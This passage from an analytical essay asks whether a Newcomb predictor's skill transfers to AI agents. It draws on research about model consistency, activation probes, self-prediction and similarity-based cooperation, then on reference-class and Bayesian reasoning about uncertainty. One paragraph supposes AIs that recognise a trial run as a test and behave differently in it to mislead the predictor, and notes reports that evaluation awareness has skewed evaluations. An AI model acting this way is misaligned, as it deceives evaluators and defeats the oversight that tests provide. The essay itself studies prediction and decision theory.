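Real models vary in how random their choices are. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, gave each model each decision in a repeated prisoner's dilemma 50 times. Four of the models cooperated all 50 times in the first round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated 41 times. But after a round in which it had exploited the other player, GPT-5 cooperated only 27 times out of 50. At that rate, a fresh copy of GPT-5 given the same decision would match the original's choice 50.3% of the time. The researchers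 used settings that make answers relatively consistent, so other settings could produce more variation.

### When the copy faces a different situation

A model that always gives the same answer to one prompt may give a different answer if the prompt changes slightly. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to their prompt, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting almost every time. A predictor who left one such line out of the prompt could run a thousand copies, see them all one-box and still predict the AI's choice incorrectly.

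The copy's settings have to match too. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to answer a question with reasoning switched off but answered it with reasoning switched on. An update between the forecast and the choice can have a larger effect, as Kimi's training showed.

They also measured how well a model's behaviour in one set of scenarios predicts its behaviour in similar ones. Their tests covered 12 models (counting some twice, with and without reasoning) and nine kinds of behaviour, such as lying under pressure and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. For each test, they generated new scenarios from a description of the real ones and ran the model on them. The average correlation between the model's behaviour in the new scenarios and in the real test was only 0.14, although it was 0.56 for a test in which AI agents could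 resort to acts such as blackmail. Being able to run the same model is therefore of limited use to a predictor that doesn't have the exact input the model will receive.

The predictor may also lack some of the agent's input when she makes her forecast. An agent that can search the web or read its owner's email may find an argument for two-boxing after she has closed the box. To keep this from upsetting her forecast, she would have to give the copy everything the agent will later see, or cut the agent off from new information.

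The AI may also recognise the advance run as a test and behave differently in it. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some evaluations. Suppose that 50 of 100 AIs one-box for real money and 50 two-box, but that 20 of the two-boxers recognise the advance run and one-box in it to mislead the predictor. The predictor is right about all the one-boxers and 60% of the two-boxers, so J is 0.6. If all the two-boxers did this, she would fill every box and J would be zero.

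An AI's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't make a trial run less predictive if the AI is equally suspicious of the real offer. If it takes both for tests, it will choose the same way twice. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that models suspected a test about as often in OpenAI's simulated conversations as in ordinary use, unlike in traditional evaluations. An exact copy of the AI, given exactly the same input, could not tell the trial from the real offer.

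### Looking inside the model

A predictor with access to the model's internal activity can look for signs of a choice before the model states it. Researchers do this with a *probe*, a simple formula they fit to the activity to estimate something about the model. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave two reasoning models requests and descriptions of software tools, and trained probes to predict whether each model would use a tool.

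The probes predicted a model's choice before it had written any of its reasoning. Their AUC was above 0.90 for both models on both sets of requests, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. If the probe's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for each choice, AUCs of 0.90 and 0.95 correspond to a J of about 0.64 and 0.76.

The researchers then altered the activity to push the model toward the other choice. This changed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the requests, while an unrelated alteration of similar size changed none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool was a volume control. It originally replied that it couldn't play music. After the alteration, it wrote out reasoning that led it to set the volume to 100. So the written reasoning sometimes justified a choice that the earlier activity had favoured.

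These probes had an advantage over a Newcomb predictor because they were used on different requests, many of which clearly did or did not call for a tool. Two runs of the same model on the same prompt have the same internal activity until the first random draw, so a probe that reads the activity before then will make the same forecast for both, even if one run ends in one-boxing and the other in two-boxing. At best the probe reveals s, so J would again be zero for an AI that already knew s.

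A predictor could wait until the model has begun to reason, but a probe may then detect what the model is about to write instead of what it will decide. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles in which the model discusses several candidates before settling on one. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, their probe identified that candidate 97% of the time. A probe for the final answer, applied to the same internal activity, was right 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected from guessing.

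In Newcomb's problem, such a probe might detect that the AI is about to write "both boxes" when the AI will only consider that option and then reject it. However, with a different model, task and probe, Han and colleagues could read the final answer more easily than the next candidate. They could not tell which of these differences was responsible.

### Asking models to predict themselves and each other

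A predictor might also ask the AI what it would choose, or ask another AI that knows it well. Asking the AI itself relies on *introspection*, which researchers usually test by checking whether a model predicts itself better than an equally informed outsider does. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes early work by Laine and colleagues, who found that models including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 could predict their own answers somewhat well. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour. These models predicted themselves better than other models did when given the same prompts.

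Other researchers objected that the more similar two models are, the better one predicts the other, and that a model is most similar to itself. This objection matters for the theory of introspection but hardly affects a Newcomb predictor, who needs accurate forecasts. A close relative of the AI could supply them whether or not either model can introspect.

In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues tested models without training them for the task. In the test closest to Newcomb's problem, a model faced an ethical dilemma with two options and had to predict, without reasoning first, what it would choose after reasoning. Scores ranged from 54% for Hermes 4 405B to 70% for Llama 3.3 70B. When models had to predict a particular word of their own reply, such as the seventh, the best score was 60%. Across all the tasks, models predicted themselves better on average than other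 models predicted them (p = 0.021). For the dilemmas, the paper gives one score per model rather than a hit rate for each option, so we can't calculate J from it.

With GPT-5.2, the researchers found that this prediction was closer to what the model chose after reasoning than the choice it made when it answered the dilemma immediately. So a predictor who saves time by running a copy with reasoning switched off might do better to ask the copy what it would choose after thinking than to ask it to choose.

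Blandfort and Pawar reached a much less favourable conclusion about models' self-knowledge. They asked models to forecast how often they would behave in a certain way in different situations, then correlated the forecasts with the measured rates.

| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's account of itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
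| The model's account of AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Larger models did not describe themselves significantly better. When a high rate of a behaviour was harmful, models also estimated their own rate at about 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. Training a model on records of its own behaviour could improve its forecasts of that behaviour, but the training also changed the behaviour, so the forecasts partly described how the model had behaved before training.

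Naphade and colleagues asked for a prediction of the model's response to one prompt, which is also what a Newcomb predictor has to forecast. Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across many prompts, and they suggest that a model doesn't represent such a rate in any single place. Their results are therefore weaker evidence against asking an AI what it would do with a specific pair of boxes than against asking it what kind of agent it is. Their correlations also compare situations with one another, so they can't be converted into a J for one situation.

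Their best forecasts were made without consulting the model. A predictor with no data on an AI could use data on other AIs, which would probably be more relevant than her record on people. Even if she then made the same forecast for every AI, an AI that didn't know how AIs generally choose could treat its own choice as evidence of how other AIs had chosen, and therefore of her forecast.

There have also been small demonstrations of Newcomb's problem itself. Summify's *LLMs and Newcomb's Problem* summarises a Computerphile video in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted Claude 3.5 Haiku's choice. Haiku at first resisted treating the question as a real decision, but after some encouragement it took one box, as Sonnet had predicted. One correct forecast is almost no evidence of a predictor's accuracy, particularly since all nine models in the 2025 survey said they would one-box. In another informal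 demonstration, a person played the predictor against a language model.

### Telling models how similar they are

If similar models make similar choices, a model that knows another resembles it can treat its own choice as a forecast of the other's, as Lewis's prisoners can. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested whether models reason this way. They told nine models that another agent's decision-making was "X% similar to yours", with X going from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and asked each model ten times at each level what it would do in a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earned one extra point and the other agent's cooperation was worth two, so r was 0.5.

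| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rose from never at 0% to always, at scores of 60% to 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rose to 70% at a score of 80%, then fell to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Never cooperated |
| GPT-4o | Mixed its choices at every score, cooperating slightly more as the score rose |

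Without any similarity score, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Many models treated the score as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice. If that agent defects whenever it doesn't match them, J equals the score, and cooperation is worthwhile above 50%. Six models behaved roughly like an evidential theorist with this belief, but needed somewhat higher scores to cooperate every time. When the researchers made the other agent's cooperation more valuable, which lowers r, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the score reached 10% to 30%.

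The models paid much less attention to where the score came from. The researchers told them it was based on one of ten sources, including moral dilemmas, personality questions, Newcomb-like problems, dice rolls and coin tosses. Cooperation was about the same for nearly all the sources. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the dice and coins as uninformative, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. An AI that accepts agreement between coin tosses as a reason to cooperate might also accept a predictor's success with people as a reason to one-box.

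Kundu and colleagues then measured similarity between five of the models in two ways. The first was usually the share of questions on which two models gave the same answer. In the second, each model read its partner's answers and reasoning and judged how similar they were to its own. The models then played each other with the resulting similarity scores. An average of 1 point meant that both always defected, and an average of 2 points meant that both always cooperated.

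| Source of the similarity score | Points, score from matching answers | Points, score from models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult academic questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |

On the academic questions, the models often gave different answers but judged themselves very similar, and this was enough to make them cooperate often instead of defecting almost constantly.

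The rate at which two models' answers match can also overstate how well one model's choice predicts the other's. If two models each cooperate 95% of the time, independently of each other, they will choose the same way 90.5% of the time. But each is 95% likely to cooperate whatever the other does, so J is zero.

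## How should doubt about transfer enter the calculation?

The untested AI doesn't know whether it is easier to predict than a person, harder, or impossible to predict. It must either turn this uncertainty into a single value of J, so that it can use the rule J > r, or use a different rule.

### Which record applies?

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised taking a probability from the narrowest reference class for which there are good data. There are no such data for AIs, so the class to use is the next one up, everyone the predictor has assessed. Read literally, Reichenbach's rule therefore gives a 99% probability that the predictor is right about the AI, although everyone else in that class is human.

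Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* explains why a lack of data on a narrow class doesn't rule out using data on a wider one. Everyone belongs to a class of which she is the only member. If having no data on that class prevented us from using a wider one, nobody could ever apply a statistic to herself.

But the AI can have evidence about itself that isn't a frequency. For instance, it may know that the predictor reads faces and that it has no face itself. Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, treats Reichenbach's rule as one case of a broader requirement to use all the relevant evidence one has. In his example, the chance of rain in a sunny region is 20%, but 95% when the barometer has fallen, so somebody who has seen it fall should use the 95%. The AI is more like somebody who has seen an unfamiliar instrument change and doesn't know what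 weather usually follows.

The usual argument for gathering all the evidence doesn't cover Newcomb's problem. I. J. Good proved in the 1960s that free evidence never lowers a decision-maker's expected utility, but Schurz notes that the proof requires her choice to be independent of circumstances she cannot influence. An evidential theorist violates this condition when she treats her choice as evidence about the box. In the earlier example with two equally common types of subject, one-boxing was worth $950,000 to someone who didn't know her type. If she learns it first, she will take both boxes and get either $1,001,000 or $1,000, an average of $501,000, so she might reasonably pay not to find out. This doesn't allow an AI to ignore what it already knows, because its probabilities are consistent only if they reflect every fact it is certain of.

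Choosing a class is harder when several classes have records. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a rodeo at which only 10 of 1,000 spectators paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout there. The probability that he failed to pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether we classify him as a spectator, a Scout or a Canadian. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem also affects people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, so the AI can't avoid it by calling its estimate a personal opinion.

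Thorn proposes a formula for these cases. If the frequencies in two classes are r₁ and r₂, and nothing is known about their overlap, he recommends

r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂))

Suppose 60% of the residents on one side of a building own cars, and 40% of those on the third floor do. For someone who belongs to both groups, the formula gives 50%. The formula works less well for the AI. Suppose this predictor is right about 99% of its subjects, while predictors in general are right about 60% of AIs. The 60% figure is a reason to expect less than 99% accuracy for the AI, but the formula gives 99.3%, because it counts any frequency above one half as further support.

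*A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* recommends model selection for legal disputes, but the method has a similar weakness here. Model selection methods typically score a statistical model higher for fitting the data and lower for complexity. Including a separate accuracy for predictions about AIs makes the model more complex, and it cannot improve the fit without results from AIs. The method would therefore put AIs and people in one class only because that is simpler.

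Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic about predictions made in large numbers. If two models fit the data equally well but give different predictions for many individuals, the results for those individuals will show that at least one model is wrong. "The skill carries over" and "the forecast is a coin toss for AIs" give the same predictions for humans but differ for every AI, so results from a large group of AI subjects would soon refute one of them. Those results wouldn't be available for predicting the first AI. Roth and Tolbert's definition also ignores disagreements about a small enough share of the population, and one AI among 10,001 subjects is a very small share.

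### Three estimates from one record

Statisticians face the same choice when they estimate success rates for several groups. A tutorial from Stan, a statistical software project, uses the records of 18 baseball players early in the 1970 season. *Complete pooling* treats all the players as equally good and gives each of them the overall average of 0.265. *No pooling* treats them as unrelated and estimates each from his own 45 turns at bat. *Partial pooling* first estimates how much players differ, then moves each player's figure toward the average accordingly. Roberto Clemente had got a hit 40% of the time. His estimated ability was 0.386 with no pooling and 0.283 with partial pooling. (He averaged 0.346 over the rest of the season.)

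Suppose a predictor has been right about all 1,000 people it has assessed, and that the AI considered every accuracy from 0 to 1 equally likely before seeing this record. After h correct forecasts in n trials, the predictor's expected accuracy is (h + 1)/(n + 2).

With complete pooling, the AI treats the 1,000 people as if they had been AIs like itself, so the estimate is 1,001/1,002, or about 0.999. With no pooling, it has no trials, so the estimate is 1/2.

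A *hierarchical model* produces estimates in between. It gives each kind of agent its own accuracy, which varies around an average for all kinds. A higher value of the parameter κ means that the kinds have more similar accuracies. The table assumes that the average is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the accuracies follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1.

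| κ | Typical spread between kinds, if the average is 80% | Expected accuracy on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0 points | 0.999 |
| 100 | 4 points | 0.996 |
| 10 | 12 points | 0.979 |
| 1 | 28 points | 0.876 |
| 0.1 | 38 points | 0.706 |
| Approaching 0 | 40 points | 0.667 |

In the last row, the predictor is either always right or always wrong about each kind of chooser. The 1,000 correct forecasts show only that it is right about humans, so they count as one observation, and the estimated accuracy is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 2/3. A million correct forecasts about humans would give the same estimate. With equal hit rates, an accuracy of 2/3 means a J of 1/3, so an evidential theorist would one-box only if the prize were above $3,000.

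These figures depend on what the AI believed beforehand. An accuracy of zero is an odd way for a predictor to fail. If the predictor instead tosses a fair coin for the kinds it can't predict, the estimate in the last row is 5/6, because the AI has a 2/3 chance of being predictable. The no-pooling estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.75 if the AI rules out accuracies below one half. An AI that starts from scratch could therefore have a J of 0 or 0.5 with the same lack of data, depending on whether it rules out those accuracies.

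### What humans can't show about other kinds

The AI can't determine the right κ from the record. We would expect the same 1,000 correct forecasts whether the predictor's method works on every kind of agent or only on people, so seeing the record shouldn't change the odds the AI gives these two possibilities.

The baseball model could estimate how much players differ because it had data on 18 of them. The predictor's 1,000 people are like 1,000 turns at bat by one player, which would let us estimate his ability very precisely but not how much he differs from other players.

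In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) discusses how to estimate the spread between groups. He usually starts by treating all values of the spread as equally likely. With only one or two groups, this gives an infinite estimate of the spread, so no data are pooled across groups. Gelman thinks this is reasonable in a sense, since such data could hardly settle how much to pool. His method needs at least three groups. Even with eight schools, starting assumptions that were all meant to be neutral led to different estimates of the spread.

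Under some models, data from a single group appear to provide an answer. In the model behind the table, a flawless record on 1,000 people is about 500 times as likely when κ is near zero as when it is infinite, because a low κ puts each kind's accuracy close to 0 or 1, which makes a perfect score on any one kind unsurprising. The apparent evidence comes from the assumed shape of the distribution, not from any comparison between kinds.

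Researchers who compare AI systems have the same difficulty. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) combines results from nine benchmarks, which it can do because some models appear on several of them. Where two sets of results share nothing, its statistical assumptions can still produce an estimate, but they "cannot supply empirical identification between disconnected components". A different predictor that had assessed both people and AIs would provide a connection. The students who watched spaceship landings assessed both, and their J with the AI was 44% of their J with people, but they are very different from a predictor that is right 99% of the time.

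### A probability that the skill transfers

A simpler approach is to give transfer itself a probability, w. (This is not the weight that Nozick put on evidential value, for which w stood earlier.) Take the predictor that is 99% accurate on people. With probability w, it has the same hit rates on the AI. Otherwise its forecast has nothing to do with the AI's choice, and the opaque box is full with some probability c. Then:

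P(full given one-boxing) = 0.99w + c(1 − w)

P(full given two-boxing) = 0.01w + c(1 − w)

J = 0.98w

The last terms cancel, so the AI doesn't need to know how a failed predictor fills the box. An evidential decision theorist one-boxes when 0.98w > r, or w > r/0.98.

| Prize M, with K = $1,000 | Stake ratio r | Break-even w |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| $10,000 | 0.1 | 10.2% |
| $3,000 | 0.333 | 34.0% |
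| $2,000 | 0.5 | 51.0% |
| $1,001 | 0.999 | None |

On the evidential calculation, an AI facing the usual stakes should two-box only if it is more than 99.8% sure that the predictor's skill doesn't transfer to AIs. If the prize were $2,000, it should one-box only if it thought transfer at least slightly more likely than not.

Skill can also transfer in part, as the students' did, and w is then the expected fraction of J that survives. If the AI gives a 40% chance to all of J surviving, 40% to half and 20% to none, w is 0.6 and J falls to 0.588.

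If doubt about transfer is independent of doubt about decision theory, the corresponding probabilities multiply. For a causal theorist who gives probability g to her choice influencing the box, the condition J > r/g then becomes 0.98wg > r. If g is 1% and w is 20%, the left-hand side is 0.00196, which is enough for one-boxing when the prize is $1,000,000 but not when it is $500,000.

### Why the average is enough for one game

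One-boxing has a higher expected payoff than two-boxing by MJ − K, so an AI that is unsure of J can put its average J into the formula. Suppose one AI is certain that J is 0.098, while another gives a 10% chance to 0.98 and a 90% chance to zero. At the usual stakes, both should expect one-boxing to earn $97,000 more than two-boxing. A risk-averse AI can also use averages if it maximises expected utility, but it must average the hit rates a and b separately.

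The spread of J matters if the AI plays more than once. Suppose the prize is $2,000 and there is a 40% chance that the skill has transferred. J averages 0.392, so the AI should two-box in a single game. But if the AI can learn over many games whether the skill has transferred, it can one-box if the skill has, and gain an average of $960 a game over two-boxing. An AI certain that J was 0.392 would have nothing to learn and should keep two-boxing. Neal requires that only the money from a single episode matter in a valid Newcomb problem, which rules out such calculations and probably means that nobody can play twice.

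Hoang suggests averaging to handle a related doubt, about whether the predictor shares the subject's prior beliefs, as his theorem assumes. The subject can assign probabilities to the priors the predictor might have, then calculate which choice is better on average. Hoang conjectures, but hasn't proved, that she should one-box as long as she gives some probability to the predictor's actual prior and thinks the predictor has learned nearly everything about her.

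### Reversed forecasts

The break-even w is low because one-boxing loses only the $1,000 if the forecast is unrelated to the AI's choice. It loses far more if the cue the predictor relies on goes with one choice in humans and the opposite choice in AIs.

Let v be the probability that the forecasts are fully reversed, so that the predictor is right about only 1% of AIs of either kind. J is then −0.98 in that case, and on average:

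J = 0.98(w − v)

At the usual stakes, the AI should one-box if the probability of transfer exceeds the probability of reversal by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. Probabilities of 60% and 10% meet this condition, and so do 0.6% and 0.1%. If every failure of transfer is a full reversal, the probability of transfer, w, has to exceed 50.05%, or 75.5% if the prize is $2,000.

A mild reversal, with J at −0.05 whenever the skill fails to transfer, also raises the break-even w at the usual stakes from 0.1% to about 5%.

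### When the choice is evidence about transfer

The formula J = 0.98w assumes that the AI's choice doesn't affect how likely transfer is. But an AI might reasonably think that it is more like a person, and so easier for this predictor to read, if it finds itself one-boxing. Let w₁ be the probability of transfer given that it one-boxes and w₂ the probability given that it two-boxes. The difference between the two probabilities of a full box is now:

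J = 0.99w₁ − 0.01w₂ − c(w₁ − w₂)

If a failed predictor fills the box half the time, c is 0.5 and J is 0.98 times the average of w₁ and w₂. The correction makes no difference if that average equals the w the AI would otherwise have used.

With other values of c, it can reverse the advice. Suppose the AI thinks w₁ is 0.6 and w₂ is zero, because it believes no AI that reasons like a person would two-box. Then J is 0.594 if the organisers leave the box empty whenever they can't read a subject, but −0.006 if they fill it. J is negative when they fill it because a two-boxer is then certain of a full box, while a one-boxer has a small chance of an empty one, since a working predictor can make a mistake. So an AI that treats its choice as evidence about transfer needs to know what the organisers do with subjects they can't predict.

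### The first trials on AIs

A few games with AI subjects can change w a lot. Suppose the AI starts out thinking the predictor is equally likely to be right about 99% of AIs, whichever choice they make, or only 50%. Each correct forecast multiplies the odds favoring 99% by 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, and each wrong one by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02.

| Results with AIs | Odds of 99% against 50% | w | J |
|---|---|---|---|
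| None | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.49 |
| 5 hits | 30 to 1 | 96.8% | 0.95 |
| 5 hits, 1 miss | 0.61 to 1 | 37.8% | 0.37 |
| 1 miss | 0.02 to 1 | 2.0% | 0.019 |
| 2 misses | 0.0004 to 1 | 0.04% | 0.0004 |

It takes six hits to outweigh one miss. Even so, an evidential theorist who has seen only one miss should still one-box at the usual stakes, because J falls below 0.001 only after a second miss. A sceptical AI that started with a w of 1% would raise it to about 24% after five hits.

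Two hypotheses, 50% and 99% accuracy, are too few for a longer series of predictions. If the predictor were right about 75 AIs out of 100, the calculation would favour 50% over 99% by more than 10²⁰ to 1, because a predictor that is 99% accurate would almost never miss 25 times. The AI would conclude that J is practically zero. But a coin toss would be very unlikely to get 75 right, and 75% accuracy with equal hit rates gives a J of 0.5. An AI that initially treated every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely would estimate the predictor's accuracy at 76/102, or about 0.745.

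One method for forecasting AI systems' test results gives the old record some influence without letting it dominate. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) take a starting estimate from public results on other tests and give it the weight of two observations. They then update it on at most 31 results from the new test. In a competition, the method's error score was 24.6% lower than that of a forecaster who always answered 50%.

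An AI could treat the predictor's human record in the same way. If it started at an accuracy of 0.75 with the weight of two observations, five correct predictions about AIs would raise the estimate to 0.93, while one miss instead would lower it to 0.50. Ten thousand human subjects would count for no more than two AIs. The choice of weight is a judgement about how different AIs are from people, and as before, the human record can't confirm it.

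The choices of the AI subjects also matter. The 50% hypothesis represents a predictor that tosses a coin, but a predictor that fails on AIs may instead fill the box for all of them. If the first five AIs all one-boxed, as all nine language models said they would in the 2025 survey, five correct forecasts would be slightly more likely from this predictor than from one that is 99% accurate. A single correct forecast of a two-boxer would rule it out, so an AI facing the choice needs results from both one-boxers and two-boxers.

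### Ranges and worst cases

Averaging requires an exact w, and an AI may have no good reason to choose 5% rather than 50%, but it can use a range instead. If it is confident that w is between 5% and 60%, J is between 0.049 and 0.588. At the usual stakes, every value in that range favours one-boxing on the evidential calculation, so the AI needn't choose between them. With a prize of $1,500, every value favours two-boxing. At $3,000, some values favour one-boxing and others favour two-boxing, so the AI needs a rule for such cases.

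Cautious rules give special weight to the worst value in the range, but they define "worst" differently. Suppose the AI can't rule out any w from 0 to 100%, and the prize is $1,000,000.

The simplest rule is to put the lowest J into the usual formula. The lowest J is zero, so the AI takes both boxes.

Another rule, *maximin*, is to choose the act whose lowest possible expected value is higher. Infra-Bayesian agents, like those in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, use a version of it. Under *minimax regret*, the AI instead considers how much expected value it could lose by choosing each act rather than the other, and picks the act with the smaller maximum loss.

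| Rule | A failed predictor tosses a coin | A failed predictor might leave every box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest J | Two-box | Two-box |
| Maximin | One-box ($500,000 against $11,000) | Two-box ($1,000 against $0) |
| Minimax regret | One-box ($1,000 against $979,000) | One-box ($1,000 against $979,000) |

Treating a failed predictor as a coin toss makes one-boxing look safe under maximin, because the opaque box is full half the time even if the predictor has no insight into AIs. The worst case for two-boxing is a predictor that works. But if a failed predictor might leave the opaque box empty every time, the worst case for both acts is an empty opaque box, and maximin favors two-boxing because it yields an extra $1,000.

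Minimax regret compares the $1,000 that a one-boxer loses if the predictor fails with the $979,000 that a two-boxer loses if it works. With only these two possibilities, it favors one-boxing, as does averaging with w set at 50%. But if the AI also can't rule out a full reversal, the largest regret for one-boxing rises to $981,000, and the rule favors two-boxing.

A cautious AI doesn't have to invent an exact w. It is also harder to exploit, because describing a predictor that might work on it isn't enough to persuade it to give up $1,000. But it still has to choose the ends of its range, and that choice can determine whether it one-boxes or two-boxes. Under the lowest-J rule at the usual stakes, it one-boxes if its range starts at 0.2% and two-boxes if its range starts at zero. If choosing an exact w is arbitrary, so is choosing between these two ranges.

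A range that starts at exactly zero also makes learning hard, because multiplying a probability of zero by any number leaves it at zero. Even after a thousand correct forecasts of AIs, the bottom of the range would still be zero, and an AI that considered only the lowest J would still take both boxes. If the range started at 0.1%, five correct forecasts would raise the bottom to about 3%.

### Can a tiny probability decide?

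The corresponding complaint about averaging is that it gives a tiny w too much influence. At the usual stakes, an AI that gives transfer a probability of 0.2% should still one-box on the evidential calculation, for an average gain of $960. But it will nearly always give up $1,000 for nothing. The organisers could also outweigh any doubt by raising the prize. With $1 billion in the opaque box, a w of just over one in a million would be enough to favour one-boxing. Philosophers call a similar problem *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger gets someone's money by promising an enormous reward that the victim can't quite rule out.

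Averaging is easier to defend if the AI faces many such offers. Suppose 500 unrelated predictors each have a 0.2% chance of being able to read the AI. If it one-boxes every time, it gives up $500,000 in total and expects to gain $980,000, because on average one of the predictors works. There is still a 37% chance that none of them works and the AI loses half a million dollars. An AI that meets only one predictor can't average its gains over many offers.

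One could instead tell the AI to ignore any probability below, say, 1%. This cut-off is arbitrary, and the result depends on how the AI divides up the possibilities. It might think of ten reasons why the predictor's skill could transfer, each with a probability of 0.5%. If at most one of them can be true, the probabilities add up to 5%. The AI would ignore all ten if it considered them one at a time, but would one-box if it considered them together.

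A large prize can also give the AI reason to doubt that the money exists. It has only the organisers' word, and it might reasonably trust them less if they promise a billion dollars than if they promise a million. If its trust falls as fast as the prize rises, raising the prize doesn't make one-boxing more attractive.

When w is very small, the possibility that the forecasts are reversed is a bigger problem than the size of w. An AI that puts w at 0.3% should one-box at the usual stakes if it is sure that the forecasts aren't reversed. If it puts v, the probability of reversal, at 0.25%, then w − v is only 0.05% and it should two-box. Few agents could tell such small probabilities apart by reflection. When w is 30%, the AI can be wrong about v by many percentage points without changing its choice. If reversal is ruled out, the calculation favors one-boxing at both 0.3% and 30%, but that result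 is only as reliable as the AI's estimate of w − v.
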